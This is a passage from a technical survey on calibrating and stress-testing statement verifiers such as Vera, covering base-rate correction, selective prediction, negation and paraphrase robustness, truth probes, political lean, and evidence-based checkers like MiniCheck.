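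Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without naming them in advance. For each example, they subtracted the model's confidence from the outcome (1 or 0). They then trained a small network to place examples with similar errors near one another, and averaged the errors within each neighbourhood. A penalty on very small neighbourhoods kept the network from isolating single examples and fitting noise. They tested the method on artificial data with three groups, whose logits were too high, correct and too low. Overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

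The method was applied to 48 combinations of 12 language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of these, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least six points, and the worst region held 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling improved calibration overall but was less reliable within these regions, and it often made well-calibrated regions worse. Correcting each neighbourhood separately reduced error in the poorly calibrated regions without harming the well-calibrated ones.

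These were general language models, not trained verifiers, and nobody has published the same analysis for Vera. But similar differences are likely for Vera, because its training data mix science exams, social situations and physical reasoning, and the same T is used for all of them.

Where the groups are known, a developer can compute ECE for each one. *Multicalibration* requires scores to match frequencies within every group in a chosen collection. Choosing the groups is the hard part. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) shows that errors in opposite directions can remain within a single topic, computer security, and uses the model's written reasoning to divide topics further. Groups can also be defined by language, and *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, across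 eight model families and more than 100 languages.

In mathematics, a learned verifier's calibration can vary considerably with the language model that wrote the solution. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. They read its score as the probability that the model writing the solution would reach the right answer, and estimated the true probability by having that model finish the solution many times. The table shows results for four of the six solution-writing models, on the MATH500 problems and on harder ones from the AIME competition. The success rate is for one attempt at a problem.

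| Model writing the solution | Success, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Success, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

The verifier was overconfident throughout. On MATH500, its error was largest on solutions from the models that succeeded least often, which makes sense because its input does not identify the model that wrote the solution. On AIME, the order reversed, perhaps because stronger models write more convincing wrong solutions.

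Temperature scaling usually failed on AIME. Park and colleagues replaced the verifier's output layer and trained it to predict the success rates, which reduced ECE to at most 0.15 on MATH500 and 0.10 on AIME. The largest improvement was from 0.24 to 0.004, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, but that model almost never succeeds, so always predicting failure would do about as well.

### When the share of true statements changes

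Even a perfectly calibrated verifier gives misleading scores if the base rate changes. Bayes' rule shows how to correct them. For a statement x,

P(true | x) / P(false | x) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(x | true) / P(x | false)]

The left side is the odds that the statement is true. The first factor on the right is the odds before anyone looks at it, which depend only on the base rate. The second measures how much more likely this statement is to turn up among true statements than among false ones. If the verifier is calibrated, its logit is the logarithm of the left side. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the second factor is the same in both settings, it drops out when one subtracts the old logit from the new:

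new logit = old logit + log-odds of new share true − log-odds of old share true

Suppose a verifier is calibrated on data where half the statements are true, and it gives a statement 0.30. The old logit is log(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. The log-odds of the old share are log(0.5/0.5) = 0. If 95% of statements in the new setting are true, the log-odds of the new share are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The new logit is 2.10, and the corrected score is about 0.89. The statement is probably true, but less likely to be true than the average statement in the new setting.

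The table shows other corrections from the same starting point.

| Score at 50% true | At 20% true | At 80% true | At 95% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The top row uses Vera's score for the claim that the marble would sink. If Vera's scores are calibrated for text in which half the statements are true, then even with that score, the claim would have a 44% chance of being correct in a stream where 95% of statements are true. Unlike temperature scaling, adjusting for the share of true statements moves some statements across the 0.5 line, so a filter that skips this adjustment will raise many false alarms on mostly true text.

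The correction assumes that true statements look the same in both settings, and that false ones do too. Flores and colleagues defend this assumption in medicine, where a disease may be more common in one population but produce the same symptoms in both. It is harder to defend for machine-written text. A better language model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are probably subtler than the wrong exam answers and random subject swaps in Vera's training data. False statements would then score higher than before, and the corrected scores would be too high.

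The old base rate can be uncertain too. Vera's binary loss gives true and false statements equal weight, which suggests 50%, but the data used to fit T were 34% true. The best evidence for 50% is the low ECE on evenly balanced benchmarks. Still, a single figure may not fit every kind of input. One set of generated knowledge, from West and colleagues, is 79% true, and its templates give the sentences a recognizable style. Vera trained on similar sentences and could have learned that most of them are true. If so, correcting for the 79% base rate would count it twice.

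The simplest way to find the new base rate is to have people label a random sample. A second method uses the verifier's known error rates. Suppose it accepts 90% of true statements and 20% of false ones, and it accepts 83% of the statements in a new stream. If p is the share of true statements, then 0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.83, so p = 0.90. Such corrections assume that the verifier's behaviour depends only on the true label and stays the same in the new data (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025).

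A third method, expectation maximization, needs neither labels nor error rates. It starts with a guess at the new share, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cautions that this method may not find the true share if the model is miscalibrated. The method also cannot raise a score of exactly zero, even if the statement is true, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero.

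### Judging only the confident cases

In selective prediction, a verifier judges a statement only when its confidence passes a cutoff and leaves the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of statements it judges, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If a filter accepted only the high bin in the invented ECE table, its coverage would be 40% and its selective risk 20%, because 8 of the 40 statements in that bin are false. The developer would have expected a risk of 5%, because the scores in the bin average 0.95. With calibrated scores, a developer can forecast the risk before anyone labels the new data.

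Lowering the cutoff raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If five answers are ranked from most to least confident and the third and fifth are wrong, the risks after one to five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Swapping the third and fourth answers would lower the average to 0.13. AURC therefore depends on the ranking and the number of errors, and temperature scaling has no effect on it.

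In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with three different rewards and had it state its confidence in each answer. They tested it on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Reward | ECE | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
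| Correct answers and calibrated confidence | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Correct answers ranked above wrong ones | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The best-calibrated model was not the best at selecting. Luo and colleagues compared confidence on questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The calibrated model's average confidence was 0.45 on the right answers and 0.39 on the wrong ones, which is close to a constant forecast and so of little use for selecting. The model trained on ranking averaged 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones.

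Luo and colleagues also tested whether a cutoff chosen on one sample works on another. On medical exam questions, they set cutoffs to reach 75% accuracy on a validation set. The calibrated model reached 81.0% there but only 72.2% on the test set, while the ranking model reached 78.9% on both. They think this suggests that the ranking model generalizes better, but the samples are too small to show it. So few answers scored above the cutoffs that the calibrated model's figures correspond to 17 of 21 correct on the validation set and 13 of 18 on the test set, and the ranking model's to 30 of 38 on each. Anyone who sets a strict cutoff for a verifier needs enough validation data to leave hundreds of statements above it.

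*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that, even with enough data, low calibration error does not establish that a system is safe for high-stakes use. The grades used to measure that error may be wrong.

### Probability of being correct and degree of plausibility

A calibrated score gives the probability that a statement is correct, not how plausible it is or what share of people would accept it.

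In Cui and colleagues' tests, Vera's large lead on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to ranking answers by degree of plausibility. Temperature scaling could not have helped, because it does not change the order of the scores.

Cui and colleagues' own method, ComPaSS, did better, but its best results come from different base models. None of the five versions in the main comparison beat Vera on every test. For example, the version that did best on colours and shapes reached a rank correlation of 0.41 on open-ended questions, against Vera's 0.46. ComPaSS has its clearest lead on shapes, where all five versions beat Vera by more than 0.12.

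The reference orderings also measure different things. The colour orderings in the CoDa dataset come from people's judgements of how common each colour is for an object, and the shape orderings come from a collection of annotated images. Frequencies in text differ from both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how often sheep are black, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the idiom "black sheep". A developer who wants graded plausibility therefore has to decide whether it means frequency in the world, frequency in text or human agreement.

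Most commonsense benchmarks are built on the assumption that people agree more than they do. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, about 23 per statement. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. While 89% agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, only 57% (12 of 21) agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up."

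Nguyen and colleagues combined the two answers into a score for how widely people agree with a statement and recognize that others agree with it. When they split the participants into two random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.60. The correlation is low partly because each half has only about a dozen ratings per statement, which makes the scores noisy. With the standard adjustment for sample size, the estimated correlation between two full samples of this size is about 0.75.

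The disagreement matters less for Vera than these figures suggest, because nearly two thirds of the statements are opinions, which Vera's fourth condition excludes. Factual statements scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on the 100-point scale. But annotators also disagree about supposedly objective statements in benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the labels. If a verifier's test set has this problem, the verifier's ECE measures agreement with one group of annotators.

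General language models are poor substitutes for a survey. Nguyen and colleagues treated the probability of "yes" from each of 35 models as the share of an imaginary population that agrees. These scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at most, and many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people were divided. Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13, while Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model related to Vera's base model, was among the best.

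Vera's binary loss could be used to train a verifier to predict agreement directly. If the label is the share of people who accept a statement, instead of 1 or 0, the loss is lowest when the score equals that share. The target score for the saying about showing up would then be 0.57. But the verifier might also output 0.57 for a statement that everyone accepts, because the model is uncertain about it. Separating disagreement among people from the model's uncertainty would require a second output, or several ratings for each test statement.

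## Stress tests: rewording, negation, shortcuts and inputs out of scope

Accuracy and calibration figures measure how a verifier performs on statements like those in its test sets, but users also enter negated statements, odd phrasings, opinions and nonsense. Liu and colleagues warn that Vera is not very robust to paraphrases and negations. They also warn that they neither trained nor tested it on moral claims, and that it returns a score even for inputs outside its scope. They do not measure these weaknesses, but their table of ChatGPT's mistakes includes two failures on negated pairs.

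| Claim | Score with "It is possible" (incorrect) | Score with "It is impossible" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A lunar eclipse the day after a solar eclipse | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| A diagonal line in a triangle | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their scores should add up to 1. For the eclipse claim, Vera's scores add up to 1.34. Solar eclipses happen at new moon and lunar eclipses at full moon, so about two weeks must separate them. Vera gives the false version a score above 0.5 and the true version a score close to 0.5, so its scores do not reflect that one sentence negates the other.

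The scores for the triangle claim and its negation add up to 1.08, so they are nearly consistent, but the false version scores higher. This looks more like an error about geometry or wording than a misread negation, since a "diagonal line" in ordinary speech can be any slanted line. Testing a claim together with its negation therefore helps to separate missing knowledge from misread negation.

These are the only failures among the nine pairs in the table, and the only pairs that contrast "possible" with "impossible". Two examples are weak evidence, but the phrase "It is possible" may raise Vera's scores in general, since statements that call something possible are usually true. The training data may also contribute, because the conversion of yes/no questions never adds a negation.

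### Probes that ignore "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested negation more systematically in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained truth probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, using simple statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." They then tested the probes on statements about a subject left out of training, and on negated versions of those statements. The ranges in the table cover probes on three of the model's layers.

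| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, all subjects, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other subjects | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Affirmative, other subjects | 43–56% |
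| Negated company statements | Affirmative, all subjects, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, because it would get them wrong whenever it got the originals right. One that handled negation perfectly would stay near 82%. The observed accuracy of 37–41% is closer to 18%. Adding several hundred negated statements about another subject raised accuracy to only a little above guessing.

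Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe only on LOVER's negation rule, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The probes satisfied the rule almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. They had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true.

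A better optimizer would not remove this problem, because many properties besides truth satisfy the same rule. Levinstein and Herrmann give "true and commonly believed" as an example. Every statement either has this property or lacks it, so the probabilities of having it and lacking it add up to 1, as they do for truth.

Later work suggests that the networks do contain the information, but the probes learned the wrong thing. In *Truth is universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler designed a classifier for both affirmative and negated statements that separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It learns one direction in the activations for truth and another for polarity (whether the sentence contains a negation). The corresponding remedy for a verifier like Vera would be to add the negation of each training statement, with the label reversed.

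### Information that does not reach the answer

A general language model can also encode whether a negated statement is true without using that information in its answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 748 pairs of negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." It compared probes with the models' preference for "True" over "False", before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

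Before post-training, the probes separated true from false perfectly in all six models. The table gives the AUROC of the answers, converted from the sensitivity measure Laubrock reports.

| Language model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
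| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. When the statement came before the question, its AUROC fell further, to about 0.07. The two figures for Gemma models before post-training are less reliable, because those models rarely favoured either "True" or "False" as the next word.

Laubrock also trained a probe on affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones. Before post-training, its AUROC was 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus. The probe had learned whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not", which suggests that the answers also depended on that match. After the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe reached 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus.

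The improvement may come from training on similar tasks. The post-training data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contain thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, and the Apertus requests often include negations. Laubrock notes that this count alone cannot establish the cause. Still, someone who asks a general model to check statements should use the post-trained version and test it on negated statements. Someone who trains a verifier from a base model need not rule out a model that answers poorly, because it may contain the information a scoring head needs.

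These statements are very simple, and the probes that scored perfectly were trained on other statements with the same template. The eclipse claim is a harder test because judging it requires knowing some astronomy as well as handling a negation.

### Unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of changes, using more than 2,000 probes on ten language models from four families. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated statements, rearranged clauses into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. Negation reverses a statement's truth value, and the other changes should preserve it.

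They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the i-th token. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. To check that perplexity measures familiarity, the team compared it with counts of word sequences in OLMo's public training data and found a strong correlation.

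Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann, they trained a new probe on each altered version of the data, so a poor result means that this kind of probe cannot separate true from false in that wording even when trained on it. On simple true/false statements, Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 under all three methods. They then fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity. A steeper negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises.

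| Method, on simple statements | Slope |
|---|---|
| Asking the model and reading the probability of "true" | −0.64 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.46 |
| Linear probe | −0.43 |

The non-linear probe's slope was steeper on two question sets, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation and cannot fall below −1. They also report −0.53 for the same probe and model on MMLU in another analysis. The slopes are good evidence that separation declines, but they are not a reliable measure of how many points AUROC falls for a given rewording.

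Larger models were not clearly more robust. With the non-linear probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest slope (−1.53), and Gemma 3 4B had the flattest (−0.07). When the researchers asked the models directly, robustness improved slightly with size. The probe result may partly reflect the probe itself, because a larger network gives it more inputs to fit to the same few thousand statements. Liu and colleagues found that Vera's accuracy rose with the size of its encoder, but its robustness to wording may not have.

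Even on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUROC fell about as fast as on the full set, though it started higher. It fell less in sociology and marketing than in history, and familiarity with a subject did not explain the difference.

Negation hardly changed the non-linear probe's AUROC, because this time the probe had been trained on negated statements. Translation reduced performance more than the perplexity of the translated statements would predict, so developers cannot rely on perplexity alone to detect inputs that are too unusual for the verifier.

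These results concern language models' representations, not Vera. A verifier that leaves the network unchanged, as a probe does, would have the same problem. Fine-tuning the network, as Liu and colleagues did, could make it more robust if the training data included varied wording, but could otherwise make it more dependent on the datasets' phrasing. Haller and colleagues also left out ordinary paraphrases, because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. The closest evidence for a scoring head is that Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models also lost accuracy on paraphrases and translations.

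### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without making a statement true. One example is the bad grammar that marked some HellaSwag endings as wrong. Another is the pairing of city and country in Laubrock's probes, since ordinary text mentions Paris with France far more often than with Peru. A verifier that relied on such pairings would do well on affirmative statements but fail on "Paris is not in France".

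Length can also become a shortcut if a model's correct answers are usually short, because a probe trained to recognize correct answers may learn to prefer short ones. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to recognize whether that word described the answer correctly. The word was right for half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer nor the word predicted the label by itself.

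They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other question sets. Each cell gives the AUROC with ordinary labels, then with the balanced ones.

| Language model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 |

Balanced labels did better than ordinary labels in five of the six tests on new question sets, and by about five points on average across all six. With Gemma and Llama, they did worse on TriviaQA itself, as one would expect if ordinary labels had let the probe use shortcuts specific to that dataset.

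However, a probe that can combine two features can still use the length shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that predicts a match only for short answers with "True" and long answers with "False" will be right 70% of the time without using any factual information. The probes in the table are non-linear, so they could learn this rule. The two setups also read the activations at different tokens, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps the added word prompts the language model to compare the answer with what it has stored.

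Matching the true and false statements for length and style is a more direct remedy. CCSG tries to do this by changing only critical words when it alters statements.

A classifier trained on correct labels can still fail on other kinds of text if its examples all come from one kind. In a separate experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of German news, some written by people and some by AI. The model told the two apart almost perfectly on new articles of the same kind. Its AUROC was about 0.84 on textbook summaries but only about 0.34 on short chat messages, which is worse than guessing. Features that marked AI text in the news did not mark it in the same way in chats. The task was to identify authorship rather than truth, but a verifier trained on exam questions could fail on conversation for the same reason.

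### Labels that record beliefs

A verifier learns to predict labels, and people assign labels according to what they believe. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could fit the training data as well as truth does, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by most Westerners". Their dataset labels the statement that humans have five senses as true, though this common belief is at best a simplification. If enough labels are like this, a model that predicts common belief will score better than one that predicts truth.

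Political opinions are a useful test because they have no agreed truth value, so there is no obvious reason for a truth scorer to favour one side. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four datasets of correct and incorrect statements or answers, covering facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

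In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Twelve fair coin flips would land the same way at least 11 times less than 1% of the time, but the 12 results are not independent because they share base models and test statements.

The reward models' political lean varied by topic. Combining the overall effect with each topic's effect gives the left an advantage of 0.23 on labour unions and 0.07 on climate change, and the right an advantage of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation, all in the models' own units.

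Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, which they found in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed before training. The second was style. For instance, negations might be more common in both false and right-leaning statements. To test this, they trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts but showed no clear relationship to it on the other three datasets, so they leave the cause open.

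Pretraining is a plausible source of the lean, because its data includes a great deal of political text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases in reward models to this stage. If the lean does come from pretraining, cleaning the truth labels will not remove it. Alternatively, the test statements may not be pure opinion. A statement about climate policy may presuppose facts, and a scorer could be responding to those.

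*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left lean in chatbots, one that found a smaller lean, and one in which the lean depended on the topic. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the lean in six models with three questionnaires. But when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, and these shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left. Such audits therefore partly measure how a model adapts to its audience. This explanation applies less to a statement verifier, which receives no description of the user, but it does apply to a general language model used as a checker.

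For a verifier, equal error rates on facts matter more than equal scores for opposing opinions. To compare error rates, a developer could collect false claims that appeal to each side and measure how often the verifier accepts them. Opinions cannot be used for this test because they have no correct label.

### Neither true nor false

Vera's fourth condition requires a statement to be objectively correct or incorrect, but nothing in the model enforces this. Vera will score "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time" or a sentence about a city that does not exist. A score of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is balanced, that the model has no information about the subject, or that the question has no answer.

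Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither", to "true" and "false". They built datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings, each with affirmative and negated statements. For the third label they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no language model can have learned whether the statement is true. They tested several kinds of probe on 16 language models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

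Some of the probes had learned only "true" and "false". To let these abstain, the researchers used conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of possible labels. It works as follows for a verifier with scores between 0 and 1:

1. On labelled calibration data, measure how far each score is from its correct label. A true statement with a score of 0.7 is 0.3 away.
2. Find the distance that covers 90% of these statements, say 0.6.
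3. For a new statement, keep every label within that distance. A score of 0.9 keeps only "true", while a score of 0.5 keeps both labels.
4. Give a verdict if exactly one label remains, and otherwise abstain.

With a small correction for sample size, the resulting sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided that the new statements resemble the calibration data. Statements about invented cities do not, and the two-label probes often classified them as true or false with high confidence, so abstaining on middling scores did not help. When asked directly, the language models tended instead to overuse one label. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, chose "false" too often.

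Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, learns one direction each for true, false and neither, and converts the three results into probabilities. It also uses every token instead of only the last, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is not settled until the final name appears. It transferred better to new subjects than the other probes. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that a single scale from false to true loses some information.

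However, the invented names may make the third label too easy. A probe could detect strange spellings instead of a lack of knowledge, and might then miss a real but obscure town or a disputed claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their method needs testing on more natural examples.

Vera would probably give many nonsensical statements a low score, because random subject swaps trained it to treat odd combinations as incorrect. This would do little harm in a filter that keeps only high-scoring statements, but a tool that reports errors to users would mark these statements as false even though nobody can judge whether they are true.

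Liu and colleagues suggest adding a scope guard, a separate check that decides whether the verifier should score an input, but they did not build one. The simplest design is a classifier trained on valid statements and on examples of each kind of invalid input, such as questions, opinions, fiction and sentences that depend on missing context. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* gives some support for this approach. It describes a probe meant to detect lies that also reacted to fiction and tended to react to negations. Adding fictional content to the training examples made the probe more specific. A guard can only be expected to recognize the kinds of input included in its training, so it also needs testing on other kinds.

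### A test kit

The table lists proposed tests for a new verifier and its scope guard. The thresholds are suggested starting points, not established standards, and a high-stakes use would need stricter ones.

| Test | Inputs | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Paired negations | Statements and their exact denials | The share of pairs with both versions judged correctly is at most 5 points below accuracy on the affirmative versions |
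| Paraphrase sets | Five rewordings of each statement, plus a version with typos | At least 90% of sets get the same verdict throughout, and accuracy on the worst type of rewording is at most 5 points below the original |
| Swapped entities | One swap that reverses the truth value and one that should not matter | The verdict changes after at least 90% of the first kind of swap and at most 5% of the second, among statements judged correctly before |
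| Nonsense | Statements with invented names, and their denials | The guard rejects at least 95% |
| Opinions | Moral claims and matched pairs of opposing political views | The guard rejects at least 95%, and the average scores of the two political sides differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations |
| Valid statements | Ordinary statements that meet all five conditions | The guard accepts at least 95% |

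Evaluators should score a statement and its negation as a pair, which counts as correct only if both verdicts are right. A verifier that ignores "not" gives both versions the same verdict and gets one of them right, so its per-statement accuracy is 50% but its paired accuracy is zero. A verifier that handles negation well but lacks a fact gets both versions wrong, so its paired accuracy should be close to its accuracy on affirmative statements.

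The negated statements should use several forms, including "not", "never" and "impossible". They need checking because adding "not" does not always reverse a general statement. For example, "Dogs are brown" and "Dogs are not brown" are both poor descriptions of dogs. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) combines transformation rules with automatic checks and validation by language models and people. The same procedure is sensible for paraphrases and swaps.

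In a word-swap test, replacing "bicycle" with "tricycle" in "A bicycle has two wheels" should reverse the verdict, while replacing "Arnold" with "Maria" in a sentence about waiting for a bus should not. If the verifier is a general language model, another test attributes the same claim to different speakers. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studies how post-training changes which speakers' claims such models accept as true.

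The criteria work only in combination. A verifier that scores everything 0.9 would pass a consistency test on paraphrases, and a guard that rejects everything would pass the tests on nonsense and opinions. For political opinions, the developer should switch off the guard and compare the raw scores, because the guard will miss some opinions when the verifier is in use.

Each test also needs enough items. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) extended two small test sets to 750 sentence pairs each, one on negation that had 18 pairs and one on reversed roles that had 44. The measured performance of 22 language models fell by 20–57%. A result of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points with 18 pairs and about 3 points with 750, so 18 pairs are too few to test a criterion that allows a loss of only 5 points.

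## Checking against evidence or asking a general language model

A statement verifier can handle negation and rewording well but still lack the facts required to judge a statement. Vera, for example, cannot determine who runs a company this month. A developer can instead use a checker that compares the statement with a supplied document, or ask a general language model, which has stored far more facts.

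| Checker | What it needs | What it can judge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement verifier | The statement, after one training run on labelled statements | Commonsense claims similar to its training data | It also scores facts it never learned, and nothing in the score shows this |
| Evidence-based verifier | The statement and a relevant document | Any claim the document settles, including recent or private facts | It accepts false claims that a document supports, and rejects true ones when the search misses the evidence |
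| General language model | A prompt, ideally with a few worked examples | Widely reported facts, and claims that take several steps of reasoning | It tends to accept false statements, including outdated ones |

General language models can also read documents, so they compete with evidence-based verifiers as well as with Vera.

### Training a small model to read evidence

In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained small models to judge whether a document supports a sentence. The best was a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. Earlier small checkers struggled with sentences that contain several facts, and with facts whose support is spread across the document. In one example, a summary says that airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the interview being summarised, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects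 only the labour one. The interview therefore does not support the summary, although most of the summary matches it.

Real errors like this are slow to collect and label, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 build training examples. Their first method starts with a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For an invented fact such as "The bridge is older than the station", these could be "The bridge opened in 1890" and "The station opened in 1910".
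3. GPT-4 writes a document that covers all these sentences. The claim and this document form a "supported" example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one of the sentences. If the remaining information no longer establishes the fact, the claim and the new document form an "unsupported" example.

The second method starts with documents written by people, which are more realistic. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from the document one at a time and have GPT-4 check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

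The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset of text pairs labeled by whether one text implies the other. AlignScore, the strongest earlier small checker, was trained on 4.7 million examples.

LLM-AggreFact is a collection of ten datasets with human labels, and most of its claims come from language models. On this collection, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking all 13,000 or so test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

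Splitting the test claims into single facts before checking them raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. It also cost two to four times as much, so a developer who already has the document can usually check whole sentences.

### Supported is not the same as true

The labels in these training examples record whether the document supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. When GPT-4 leaves out the sentence about the station, the truth of the claim about the bridge doesn't change, but its label changes to "unsupported". Because the same claim appears with both labels, a model has to use the document to fit the data and can't do so by memorizing which claims are true.

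*FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025), a project on financial claims, also altered figures in the documents. Suppose a company's revenue grew by 12% and the altered report gives 14%. The correct label for the claim "Revenue grew by 12%" is then "unsupported", although the claim is true. A verifier trained this way learns to follow the document even when it is wrong. This is useful for checking a summary but dangerous when the documents come from an open web search.

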